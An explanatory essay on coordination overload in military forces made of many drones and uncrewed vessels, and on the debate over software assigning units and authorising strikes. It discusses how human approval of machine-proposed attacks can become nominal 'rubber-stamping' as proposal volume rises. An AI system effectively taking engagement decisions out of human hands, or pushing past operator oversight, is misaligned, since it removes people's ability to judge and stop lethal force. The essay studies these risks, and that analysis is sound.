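# Coordination Overload and the Automation of Military Command Decisions

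## What coordinating a dispersed force requires

Coordination overload occurs when matching units, sensors, weapons and tasks takes more attention or time than military commanders and their staff have. Commanders have always had trouble keeping track of their forces, but the problem is changing as armed forces move from a few large crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles towards many small ones, often uncrewed. Some military writers conclude that software will have to take over much of the matching. Others fear that software will then also make the decision to attack, regardless of the rules on human approval.

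Hunting a mobile missile launcher shows what this coordination involves. The launcher is typically a truck that can fire from a road or a clearing, then drive off and hide. An attacker has to find it, confirm what it is, choose a weapon and hit it before it moves.

### One ship, then thirty units

Suppose a single destroyer has the job. Its helicopter spots a suspicious vehicle near the coast and sends back pictures. Sailors in the operations room compare them with other reports and plot the position. The captain decides to attack, and the crew fires one of the ship's own missiles.

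This sequence of sensing, deciding and striking is a kill chain. *Mission (Command) Complete* (McGiffin, 2024) divides it into five functions: sensors collect information, communicators relay it, processors analyse it, a decider picks a response and effectors carry it out. McGiffin, a US Army captain, gives the example of a tank, which holds all five functions in one armoured hull. A destroyer does the same on a larger scale. Its crew have trained together and many of them sit in the same room, so they coordinate mostly by talking. But an enemy who sinks the ship destroys the whole chain at once.

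The same job could instead go to thirty units: twelve small drones with cameras, six that relay signals, ten uncrewed boats with missiles, and two crewed vessels with commanders aboard. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) propose similar swaps in *Mosaic Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank. One example replaces three destroyers with a frigate and several uncrewed vessels.

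Somebody now has to decide which drone searches which valley, which relay carries the picture, and which boat is in range, has the right missile and is free of more urgent tasks. The destroyer's builders settled these questions when they put everything in one hull. In theory, the thirty units can form 1,440 different chains against this one launcher (12 × 6 × 2 × 10), although range, fuel and terrain will rule many of them out.

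A force with many interchangeable chains has a kill web. If the enemy shoots down one relay, the picture can travel through another. The enemy's commanders also have to guess which boat will fire and on whose information. Clark and colleagues count that confusion among the main benefits. Presenting an enemy with more possible combinations of attack than its commanders can understand or answer is called complexity imposition. But the force's own staff have to manage the same combinations, and Clark and colleagues accept that commanders and staffs working as they do today would have difficulty with so many elements.

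The staff has to produce a course of action, a proposed plan for which units do what, where and when. The plan for the destroyer is short, but the one for the thirty units has to specify the drone, the relay, the boat, the routes and the timing, and somebody has to revise it when a boat loses its network connection or the truck drives away. Programs that take on this work are generally called orchestration software. They combine sensor data, propose or assign units and targets, and sequence actions across many platforms.

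Dispersal creates only part of the coordination burden. If one particular drone always reports to one particular boat, engineers have matched them in advance and the staff has little left to coordinate. Clark and colleagues describe a progression from self-contained units like the destroyer, to fixed links like this one, to kill webs that commanders can rearrange before a mission, and then to forces that recombine during it. The load rises along that progression even if the number of units stays the same.

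### Who decides what

American doctrine, as McGiffin quotes it, treats command as the art of motivating and directing people and organisations, and control as managing forces in line with the commander's authority. In the launcher hunt, the commander decides that the launcher matters more than a radar station down the coast, forbids strikes near a village, and is responsible for the result. Control consists of picking a drone, a relay and a boat. Clark and colleagues base their proposal on this split, with people commanding and machines controlling.

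Command and control are hard to separate. The same doctrine describes control as inherent in command, and Black, Lucas and colleagues (2024), in *Command and Control in the Future*, a RAND Europe paper for the UK Ministry of Defence, found no straightforward definition of the pair. They treat the two as a single system of people, organisations and technology. This makes practical sense, because if software sends the drones up the northern valley, the commander never gets to decide what to do about a launcher in the southern one. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the capacity to decide and act as something people and AI systems share through their interaction, so studying either alone misses it.

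Engagement authority is narrower than command. It is the right to decide whether to attack a particular target. The destroyer's captain, or an officer acting for the captain, holds it. In the dispersed force, it could stay with an officer on one of the crewed vessels. The commander could also pre-delegate it, which means granting it in advance to a subordinate or a machine for use when stated conditions hold.

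Three common phrases describe where a person stands in relation to a weapon, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the categories in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons:

- With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and engage targets while a person watches and can stop it.
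- With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets with no further human action once somebody has switched it on.

The American Security Project, a US think tank, cites Project Maven as an example of the first arrangement. Maven's software picks out possible targets in drone footage and passes them to people, who decide. The think tank's example of the second is the Phalanx, a ship's gun that can engage incoming missiles by itself, while a sailor can still abort.

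A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, suggests abandoning these phrases because they falsely imply continuous human oversight. US policy asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains can mean a human decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. The phrases also cover the attack but leave out most of what comes before it. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so software that only steers the camera drones would seem to fall outside it, even though that software affects which targets people can consider.

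### From DARPA's mosaic to cheap drones

In August 2017, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, presented "mosaic warfare", which became the best-known name for a force that recombines in battle. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017) argues that stealth aircraft, advanced satellites and precision munitions were losing their strategic value as comparable technology spread. New American systems took so long to develop that they could be obsolete on delivery, and losing a large, single-purpose aircraft to enemy fire was a serious setback. DARPA wanted simple, cheaper "tiles" that commanders could link on demand and treat as expendable. Tom Burns, who directed the office, said that success would let the United States "inflict vast levels of complexity on an adversary".

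DSIAC's *DARPA's Mosaic Warfare* likens the field commander to a child who builds a LEGO spaceship from a drawer of jumbled pieces, without a kit or a blueprint. The comparison shows a drawback as well as the appeal, because without a blueprint someone has to do the design work that would otherwise have been finished beforehand. Concern about who or what would end up doing such work predates mosaic warfare. Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* appeared in the US Army War College's quarterly in 2001, sixteen years before the concept was announced. The 2020 study by Clark and colleagues makes a much fuller case for mosaic warfare than the 2017 announcement, but it isn't an outsider's view, because DARPA sponsored it and Dan Patt, one of its three authors, had been deputy director of the office that launched the idea.

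Cheap drones have made coordination overload a general problem. In 2017 it could still be seen as one that a rich military might create for itself by choosing an ambitious design. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a memorandum from the US Department of War (also still the Department of Defense), puts adversaries' combined output at millions of uncrewed systems a year. An army that buys many drones faces the matching problem even if it has not adopted the theory of mosaic warfare.

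American purchasing reflects this. In *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit offered up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken or typed intent into instructions for machines, citing the growing arsenal as the reason. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a new organisation to unite the military's drone operations. By November the orchestrator project had moved forward, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), and its stated aims included reducing the operator's workload. These sources show that officials take the load seriously, but they don't establish how much of it one person can handle, because they only describe what the buyer intends.

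### The overload argument in six steps

The argument that connects many small units to a loss of human control runs as follows.

1. More units. Armed forces spread their sensors, weapons and command posts over many small platforms. This is a choice about what to buy, though an enemy's purchases can push a force towards it.
2. More combinations. Each added unit can join many chains, so the possible pairings grow faster than the number of units. The growth is arithmetic. How many of the pairings a commander really has to weigh is an empirical question.
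3. Less time. Targets move and the enemy reacts before a staff can compare the options. This is empirical too and varies with the fight, although commanders sometimes choose a fast tempo in order to unbalance the enemy.
4. Software proposes. The force gives the matching to a program, which puts forward courses of action or targets. This is a choice.
5. People approve. The force keeps a rule that a person must consent before an attack. This is a choice of law and policy.
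6. Authority moves in practice. Proposals arrive faster than anyone can assess or refuse them, so consent becomes nominal approval and the program in effect decides. This is an empirical claim about how people behave under load.

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, describe a version of the last three steps in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. They expect officers who face a backlog of decisions to improvise by bundling many small approvals into one, deferring to the machine, or changing its settings without permission. An officer who bundles approvals is officially in the loop but in practice on the loop. Hill and Gerras infer this mostly from the psychology of people under pressure, so the predictions need testing with people who do such work.

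Even if the combinations multiply and time is short, it doesn't follow that software must do the matching. A commander could leave some units out of the fight, fix the pairings beforehand, divide the force among more officers or accept a slower attack. Each option has drawbacks, which in a hard fight might lead to defeat. But whether they would is a judgement about military advantage, and an opponent of automation can dispute it while accepting the arithmetic.

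### Four sources of load

Writers on military automation often conflate four pressures that have different causes and remedies: information overload, insufficient tempo in fast-moving events, the coordination of large and diverse groups, and lost communications. Black and colleagues list the first three separately as future difficulties.

Too much information is the oldest of these problems. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* traces how general staffs grew more elaborate between the world wars to process more of it. In the launcher hunt, there are too few people to watch the twelve video feeds. Software that sorts pictures can relieve this problem without assigning any boats.

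Having too many units is a separate problem, and the one that the term "coordination overload" describes most directly. Even if the launcher's position is certain and fits on one line of text, somebody still has to choose among ten boats and find useful work for the other nine. Fewer independent units, more commanders, or software that assigns the boats would help with this, but better pictures would not.

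People can have too little time to respond even when there is nothing to coordinate. The Phalanx is one gun on one ship, and it has an automatic mode because a missile may be seconds away. McGiffin similarly says that hypersonic weapons fly too fast for a person to observe, decide and respond. These cases are good evidence for giving machines authority in advance over a narrow defensive task, but weak evidence about a staff that has twenty minutes to coordinate thirty boats.

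When communications are lost, the officer may have the time and attention to decide but be unable to reach the boat. Orchestration software at headquarters can't help then, and the decision falls to the people or machines on the spot. Clark and colleagues expect jamming to be normal in a major war and would let each commander direct only the units still in contact. Jamming strengthens the case for autonomy on board the boats, but it also complicates the overload argument because it reduces the number of units each officer has to manage.

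It is hard to say whether the total load is growing. Black and colleagues point out that nobody has robust measures of how well decisions work in such conditions, which makes it hard to show that complexity is increasing rather than just changing form.

### Four positions

Clark and colleagues argue that machine control is needed because a dispersed force is worth having only if software assigns the units while people set the aims. Critics reply that this arrangement leaves people without real control, because a person who approves what nobody could check in the time available has, in the words of Hill and Gerras, only "an illusion of human control". Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that limits set in advance on the operation and on permissible targets preserve control and responsibility even when nobody supervises the weapon live. A fourth view is that the pressure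 to automate is overstated. Big Think's *Hyperwar* lends this some support, since it puts AI-driven swarming across a whole battlefield decades away, if it comes at all.

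## The case that dispersed forces need machine control

Clark and colleagues propose "human command and machine control" to keep a force built to confuse its enemy from also overwhelming its own commanders. Later writers have taken the idea further. Some would have software do most of the work of a military headquarters. Others argue that a force will lose if it waits for a person to approve its attacks. This last claim is about who may authorise force, so it needs different evidence.

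### Why complexity burdens both sides

Complexity imposition draws on the military theorist John Boyd, who described each side in a fight as repeating a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). Orienting means working out what the other side is doing and why. Clark and colleagues think that military and commercial sensors have spread so widely that nobody can stop an enemy from observing. They aim to disrupt orienting instead, so that the enemy sees the American units but can't tell which ones matter or what they are about to do.

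The officer guarding the missile launcher cannot tell whether a drone over the northern valley is searching for the truck, relaying for another drone, or acting as a decoy, and the drone could change jobs in mid-flight. Shooting at it reveals where the air defences are. Moving the truck exposes it to other cameras, and leaving it in place gives the boats time to get into range. Clark and colleagues compare this to checkmate, where the king could escape any one of the attacking pieces but not all of them together.

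Dispersed forces also make it harder for an enemy to prepare. A country might buy ballistic missiles to keep American aircraft carriers at a distance, but then face strikes from drones, uncrewed vessels and submarines. It would have to pay for defences against many more kinds of attack or accept that some would get through. *JADC2 May Be Built to Fight the Wrong War*, a Hudson Institute paper on the Pentagon's scheme for connecting its forces, makes the same argument about China, whose commanders would have to assess and prepare for a wider range of American options.

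The burden on friendly commanders at first seems lighter than the enemy's, because they need only one chain that works while the enemy has to worry about every plausible one. A busy staff could ignore nearly all of the 1,440 chains and reuse the drone, relay and boat that worked last time.

Clark's *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* (2021) argues that staffs can't review the growing range of plans fast enough, so they fall back on doctrine and habit, which an enemy can predict. The force then loses the benefit of having many possible chains, because the enemy has to prepare for only a few. Clark expects junior officers to have the same trouble when they lose contact with headquarters, because they have no planning staff of their own. Walton's slides for NDIA, a US defence industry association, likewise call for a command system that "assesses entire option space".

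So the case for software depends on the need for unpredictability as well as the number of units. A military that disperses its forces only so that one hit can't destroy everything would manage with fixed pairings. The need for software becomes pressing when the force also has to be unpredictable, because somebody or something must keep finding good combinations that nobody has used before.

It remains uncertain how much the confusion would slow a real opponent. Clark and colleagues ran wargames on the concept, but the enemy followed a script, so the games couldn't show whether complexity had degraded anyone's decisions. They also warn that an adversary might read a puzzling deployment as preparation for an attack, or as weakness, and strike first, and that allies might take it for a lack of resolve. Clark and colleagues would therefore keep familiar ships and formations alongside the dispersed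 units.

### From task order to attack

Under machine control, a commander would begin the launcher hunt by entering a task order on a computer. The order might be to destroy a mobile launcher in the coastal sector before dawn, as the top priority, with heavy losses of uncrewed units acceptable. In the simplified system that Clark and colleagues built for their games, an order gave the task's nature, context, priority, timing, location and tolerable risk. The commander would also enter an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness. The software would list the units it could still reach through any jamming, and the commander would choose which to make available.

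The software then asks those units for bids, which are data packets reporting where each unit is, what it carries and what condition it is in. A bid's quality depends on how much the unit would add to a working kill chain, so speed, distance, mechanical state and likelihood of success all count. The software assigns units to the highest-priority tasks first. Clark and colleagues liken this to a ride-hailing service, which gives a trip to the driver who has a suitable car and can arrive soonest. In the launcher hunt, the software might choose a boat farther out because the nearest one has a failing engine or is already assigned to something more urgent.

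The software uses the bids to assemble force packages, which are groups of units for particular tasks, and simulates how they would fare. It then offers the commander one or more courses of action, each specifying the units, their tactics and their movements. The version in the games offered three, each covering all the commander's tasks. Unlike a human staff, the software could work through every combination and find plans that no staff would normally consider. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that some of these plans may have a lower chance of success than standard tactics, but think they could do better in practice because the enemy wouldn't expect them.

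That makes the simulations very important. A detailed model that takes minutes to run is no help with a decision due in seconds, so Clark and colleagues suggest machine learning models that compare a proposed plan with past operations. Deep neural networks need large amounts of data that closely resemble the real situation. Such data is scarce for electronic attacks on air defence radars, and some of it may come from imitation radars. Other techniques can learn from less data, but their predictions are also hard to trace back to it. Clark and colleagues want the software to explain each plan, for instance with a diagram of the movements, the kill chains and the communications they require. An explanation would help a commander spot a plan that depends on a broken radio link, but it would be much less help in judging whether an unorthodox attack will surprise the enemy. Past operations presumably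 offer little evidence about that.

The commander reviews the proposals against the strategy and any guidance from superiors, then picks one or rejects them all. In the games, participants who rejected every proposal couldn't write their own plan and had to change the task order and rerun the software. Clark and colleagues saw this restriction as an advantage because it stopped commanders from slipping back into predictable habits. It also meant that commanders could alter priorities, ask for more reconnaissance or express a preference for crewed units, but couldn't directly swap one boat for another. Each rerun takes time, during which units may move out of position, lose contact or sink. Clark and colleagues expect the delay to be much shorter than in ordinary planning, but they admit that repeated reruns would give up some of the concept's intended speed.

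Once the commander has chosen, human staff send the orders to the units. At a later stage, Clark and colleagues would let the software issue the orders. The units report when they finish, when they can't complete the task, or when they meet a condition the order told them to report, such as an unexpected enemy force. The commander consents once, by choosing a course of action, and the sequence has no separate step for approving each shot. Unless the order tells the boats to check back before firing, the commander might not hear about the launcher again until after they have hit it.

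Clark and colleagues describe the commander's review as "a natural upper limit" on how many tasks one commander can manage. This is awkward for their concept, which gains much of its strength from running many tasks at once. They respond by adding commanders, with the software dividing a large force into cells that each have their own leader, some of them very junior. They don't propose dropping the review to raise the limit. In their terms, a system that chose its own tasks, wrote its own orders and approved its own plans would be general AI, and they ask only for narrow AI that predicts how operations will turn out.

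But they expect the review to become lighter. Commanders would scrutinise proposals closely at first, then accept them more readily as the software built up a record of success. If the time a commander spends on each proposal falls from ten minutes to one, the upper limit rises tenfold without anyone deciding to raise it.

### Staffs built around AI agents

In the 2020 design, software matches units to tasks, and the rest of the headquarters could stay much as it is. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) would rebuild the headquarters too. Their report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is about AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through several steps and can work with other programs.

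American and NATO headquarters divide their staff into numbered sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and so on, a pattern that Jensen and Strohmeyer trace to Napoleon's army. They consider it too slow and too large, and expect agents to cut the time for a decision from days to minutes. They set out three replacements:

- The Networked Staff keeps the familiar sections but gives each one a small human team and its own agent. In the launcher hunt, an intelligence agent would estimate where the truck might go and pass this straight to the agent planning the strikes. Experts review what the agents infer before it reaches the commander, a check that Jensen and Strohmeyer say "could slow data flows".
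- The Relational Staff has fewer people. Separate clusters of agents each produce a complete plan in seconds, and a human "switcher", probably the commander, compares the results. One cluster might plan an ambush on the coast road while another plans an immediate strike. The design depends heavily on the switcher's experience and on the switcher staying alive.
- The Adaptive Staff puts a small human team to work with a planning agent. Other agents keep adjusting its plans as supplies, readiness and the enemy's movements change, and the commander steers the process and makes the decisions.

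Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer the Adaptive Staff. Its average score against three Chinese campaigns (a blockade, a missile bombardment and a landing) was 4.39, compared with 3.90 for the Relational Staff and 3.59 for the Networked Staff. The scores came from three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which assessed the designs on paper. Officers discussed the models' answers in three workshops of about ten people each. The difference in scores is statistically significant, which shows that the models tended to score one design higher, but not that a real headquarters would work faster with it. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative".

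In discussing a blockade, they also give a reason for keeping people in a slower process. At the start of a crisis, when the rules are ambiguous and political stakes high, they think a human switcher could prevent a local clash from growing into a war. They cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They still choose the Adaptive Staff overall because they expect rapid adjustment to be an advantage later in a conflict.

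The Pentagon's AI office funded the report. Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon, and the study ran on the company's Donovan platform. These ties are a reason to want trials by someone without a stake in the result, though they don't refute the argument.

In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) predict that an adversary with AI agents would outpace Western headquarters that work in cycles of 24 to 72 hours, and that the first side to adopt such agents would gain an overwhelming advantage. They still keep people "on the loop", using automated tools to supervise the agents that do the planning. Tadross and Strohmeyer disclose that they are executives at Scale AI. In *Swarms are For Agents, Not Just Drones*, Van Roo (2025) wants thousands of agents to speed up government work, from paperwork to command, but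 has people decide before the agents act. Van Roo discloses heading a company that builds AI agents for the Pentagon.

### The side that waits for approval

David Petraeus, a retired US general, and Isaac Flanagan predict in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." They have in mind formations of air, ground and sea machines that coordinate among themselves and keep attacking when jamming cuts them off from their commanders.

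Commanders would then do most of their work before the battle. Petraeus and Flanagan want them to specify which targets and actions the machines may choose, where and for how long, what the machines must never do, when they must abort, and how they should respond to unforeseen events. A commander might authorise strikes on enemy armoured vehicles inside a certain corridor but require human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. People would monitor the mission and could redirect or stop it while communications lasted. They would also still decide whether to escalate, how to deal with civilian populations, and whether a strike serves its political purpose.

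Under pre-delegation, the commander authorises a type of target in a certain place, and the software decides whether a particular vehicle qualifies. Petraeus and Flanagan acknowledge that if both sides' systems respond to each other at machine speed, an exchange could escalate within minutes without any commander having intended it.

Petraeus and Flanagan's evidence from Ukraine is stronger on lost communications than on overload. Ukrainian crews routinely launch drones knowing that jamming will cut the link within minutes, so the drone has to finish the job alone or fail. Their best example of coordination relied on people. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only uncrewed systems in the initial assault. Pilots in separate places watched shared video and timed their actions themselves, and the machines didn't communicate with one another. Petraeus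 and Flanagan say that only thousands of drones can yet find and strike targets without continuous human control, while millions are remotely controlled, so their claim about which side will lose is a forecast.

Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026) argues that buying more machines won't settle the matter. It responds to the White House's request for $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare by warning that hardware without matching doctrine leads to waste and failure.

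A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argues that software can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing, but not the time a person takes to decide. On this argument, a single human approval means that "the cycle runs at human speed", whatever else the force automates. An enemy that also automates the decision does not have this limit.

In a hypothetical launcher hunt, finding and identifying the truck takes 40 minutes, the commander's decision takes two, and the missile takes eight to arrive. Software that made the first stage instantaneous would cut the total from 50 minutes to ten. Removing the commander as well would save only two more minutes. If the truck needs nine minutes to pack up and leave, those two minutes determine whether the missile arrives in time, but they would matter little against most other targets.

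The case for machine control is stronger when many decisions arrive together, even if none of them has to be made especially fast. If thirty launchers appear at once and one officer spends two minutes on each, the last decision comes after an hour. More officers could also clear the backlog, however.

The Cipher Brief begins its case with cyber defence, where acting takes almost no time and the human decision can be the slowest part. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That interval fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a day in 2026. A defender who sends each repair to a person for review may be too late to prevent an attack. The piece is more cautious about lethal force, arguing against a rush to full autonomy because the evidence for trusting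 most such systems doesn't yet exist.

An essay in Small Wars Journal applies the argument to an extreme case, a war between militaries with artificial general intelligence, in which a side that slows down to let people intervene will have its forces "shattered". The essay would leave the decision to start a war to people, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war, but it would let machines defend themselves without human authorisation once an enemy attacks. It concedes that the scenario may sound like science fiction, and it gives no reason to think that a boat hunting a truck today faces the same time pressure.

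### Assigning units and authorising force

The writers who favour machine control agree much more about planning and coordination than about permission to attack.

| Source | Work given to software | Who authorises force |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Matching units to tasks and, later, issuing orders | The commander, by choosing a course of action |
| Jensen and Strohmeyer | Drafting and revising plans across the staff | The commander |
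| Van Roo | Proposing actions and carrying them out | A person, before the agents act |
| Petraeus and Flanagan | Coordinating formations and their strikes | The commander in advance, with software applying the limits to each target |
| The Cipher Brief | Fast cyber defence | Left open for lethal strikes |
| Small Wars Journal | Fighting a war between AGI-enabled militaries | People for starting a war, machines for defence |

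The claim that software must assign units is persuasive for a force that is large, has to keep recombining and needs to surprise its enemy, but it doesn't follow that a machine must give permission to fire. To justify that, one also has to show that a person's decision would come too late, that the person can't be reached, or that there are too many decisions for the available officers. Each of these is plausible in some fights, but none is true of a commander who has a working radio, only one launcher to deal with and enough time to decide.

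The two powers are harder to separate in practice than the table suggests. In the process Clark and colleagues describe, a commander who selects a course of action accepts the software's choice of boats and permits the attack in a single decision.

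## The case that overload leaves human control in name only

Critics of automated command think that a commander's approval can become a formality without anyone ordering that or changing the rule that requires it. A staff adopts software to relieve a real burden and adapts its habits to the software, until the officer who approves an attack can no longer explain why the attack is a good idea.

### What control requires

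Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Its background paper for UN talks (Article 36, 2016) started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't exercising control in any substantive sense. The paper then set out four elements of control: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability that extends to the people who make and maintain the system.

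In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) draw on the philosophy of free will, which asks when people control their own actions, to propose two necessary conditions for human control. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander forbids strikes near a village to spare the villagers, and they flee to the next valley, a system that tracked the commander's reasons would hold its fire in the valley too. "Tracing" means that somebody can follow the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, so blaming an officer who lacked them may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

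The laws of war oblige people who plan or decide on an attack to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), argues that these rules presuppose human judgement about the particular context, which nobody can delegate to a machine. It also calls for effective supervision, timely intervention and the ability to switch a weapon off. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that operators also need other sources of information to check the system's output.

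These accounts overlap, and together they give five conditions for the officer in the launcher hunt:

- Understanding: the officer knows how the software chooses targets, where it tends to fail and what is happening around the truck.
- Time: the officer can weigh the attack before it happens, while the information is still current.
- Alternatives: the officer can compare the proposal with other options, including no attack.
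- Power to stop: the officer can refuse or cancel, and the order reaches the boat before it fires.
- Traceable responsibility: an investigator could later find a person who knew enough, and could do enough, to answer for the result.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* repeats a common complaint that people interpret the phrase "meaningful human control" in widely different ways. Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "effective" control would be just as vague until governments spell out the elements. But Article 36 does not settle how much of each element is enough, so it is easier to show that a change weakens control than to identify the point at which control is lost.

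### From supervision to nominal approval

The loss of control begins with filtering, when software picks out the clips that seem worth seeing from the camera drones' video. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of the ethics of drone swarms mainly in disaster response, notes that what operators see is already "filtered, fused, scored and prioritised". *Deciding under algorithms* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) reports that decision-support software in current wars is concentrated at this early stage, in planning and targeting. Filtering weakens understanding. The officer sees a truck with a long tube on its back but not the earlier footage of farm workers loading irrigation pipe, and has no way of knowing that footage exists.

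The software then ranks the possible attacks, so somebody must already have decided how to weigh a minute's delay against a greater risk to the village. The ranking therefore contains a moral judgement, although it looks like a calculation. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, expects the line between machine prediction and human judgement to blur in this way, which would make it hard to confine automation to minor tactical matters. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) warns that relying on such models may displace the qualitative judgement needed to decide whether civilian harm is proportionate. Ranking also narrows the alternatives an officer considers, because an officer who is short of time rarely reads the whole list.

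Next, the software presents the top option as a default, with the boat reserved and the route already plotted. Bode and Watts use a scale with five levels of control, based on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. People deliberate about a specific target before starting an attack.
2. People choose from a list of targets that a program suggests.
3. The program selects the target and a person must approve it.
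4. The program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. The program selects and attacks with no human involvement.

Replacing the list with a default moves the officer from the second level to the third. Allied doctrine, as Defense.info's *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* (2026) describes it, would call the third level "in the loop" because a person validates each action, but Bode and Watts already class it as "on the loop".

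When the force buys more drones without adding officers, the queue grows and officers have less time for each decision. Bode and Watts found that in air defence the third level can in practice become the fourth, because even where the rules require approval, the operator has only a brief chance to object at machine speed. Defense.info likewise notes that a fast tempo favours supervision over validating every action. ARI, a US policy group, argued in 2026 that short decision windows and trust in the machine turn such supervision into "rubber-stamping".

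Refusing a proposal also takes more effort than approving it, because approval needs one click and a refusal may require a written reason or, as in the wargames that Clark and colleagues ran, another run of the software. Longo describes how oversight rules become prompts on a screen, and how operators act with a later review of their choices in mind. They may keep formal responsibility but lose the practical ability to interrupt or dissent. An officer who rejects a correct proposal may have to explain why the launcher escaped. But Longo also warns that blame for accidents tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, which gives an officer who expects it a good reason to check carefully. If the officer had no real chance to check, though, investigators will have assigned responsibility to somebody who lacked control.

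Finally, officers lose their planning skills. Those who used to plan attacks now only review them, and their successors may never have planned one without the software. Bode and Watts describe operators second-guessing a process they no longer know, and report that the US Army cut the training of Patriot missile crews as its confidence in the automatic mode grew. This loss of skill damages understanding for much longer than a busy night does. It also makes the loss of human control hard to reverse, since a commander who switches off the software may find that nobody can do the work. Longo expects early choices about screens and alerts to become fixed in procedures and training, with commanders recast as "validators".

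Each of these changes has a sensible purpose, so the transfer can happen without bad intent or a formal decision. Human Rights Watch fears in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that the standard of civilian protection will gradually fall as states accept less human judgement. This sequence is plausible, but that doesn't prove that staffs follow it. A force could keep the raw video easily accessible, or require a reason for approvals as well as refusals. Longo's account comes from a literature review. Experiments on automation bias and the record in Gaza and Iran are more direct evidence of whether people stop checking.

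### Thirty seconds for each proposal

Suppose that software running the launcher hunt and other tasks along the coast produces 240 proposals an hour, and four officers review them. Each officer can spend half the hour on reviews, because radio calls, reports and handovers take up the rest. The time available for each proposal is

seconds per proposal = (3,600 × officers × share of time spent reviewing) ÷ proposals per hour

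which gives (3,600 × 4 × 0.5) ÷ 240, or 30 seconds. If the number of proposals doubles, this falls to 15 seconds. It also falls to 15 seconds if a cautious headquarters demands that two officers approve every proposal, since each one then uses up two people's time.

Now suppose a proper check takes five minutes, because the officer has to read the plan, study the pictures, find out where the villagers are and consult a source other than the software. At that pace the four officers clear 24 proposals an hour. After the first hour 216 are waiting, and a new arrival will wait nine hours. The truck could drive away within minutes. The force could assign 40 officers, let most of the opportunities pass, or accept quicker approvals. Quicker approvals may well be what happens, because only that option requires no decision by anybody senior.

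Bode and Watts report that a Patriot crew in 2003 had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Iranian crew that shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 had about ten seconds. In automatic mode, several short-range air defence systems engage a target around six seconds after detecting it. The thirty seconds in the example falls within this range and would easily satisfy the five-second minimum that ARI wants Congress to write into law. But the time limit in air defence depends largely on how fast the threat arrives, whereas the limit in the example comes from the ratio of proposals to officers, which the force can change.

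The calculation also supports a case for automation. If only one proposal in ten is an attack and the rest concern matters such as moving a relay drone, the force could let software handle the other 216 without review. The officers would then have 7,200 seconds for 24 attacks, or five minutes each, which is enough for a proper check. Automating the routine control of units can therefore make human decisions about force more careful, much as Clark and colleagues intend. Critics can answer that the 216 unreviewed decisions include where the cameras point, and so affect what the officers know about the 24 attacks. The objection has some merit, but it concerns understanding rather than time, and better access to the original pictures might largely address it.

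### How thin control became normal in air defence

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has already gone through this process. They catalogued 28 systems and studied several shootdowns in detail, including those involving the USS Vincennes and the Patriot. At least 89 militaries operate such systems.

In the Second World War, naval gunners kept an aircraft in their sights by hand while an instrument corrected for the distance it would travel before the shells arrived. Supersonic aircraft and guided missiles later left less time to respond. Navies introduced guns that could track and fire automatically, and later upgrades moved more tasks to software. The operator's job gradually changed from aiming the weapon to monitoring it.

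Bode and Watts call the resulting control "meaningless" in two senses. In a particular engagement, the system can be too fast and complex for the operator to deliberate. Over the decades, each delegation has also left people with a smaller part in choosing targets. They argue that repeated practice has created a norm, a shared understanding of what is appropriate, that no government openly proposed. Even campaigners against autonomous weapons have generally treated air defence systems as acceptable because they mostly fire at missiles, operate within tight limits and allow a human override.

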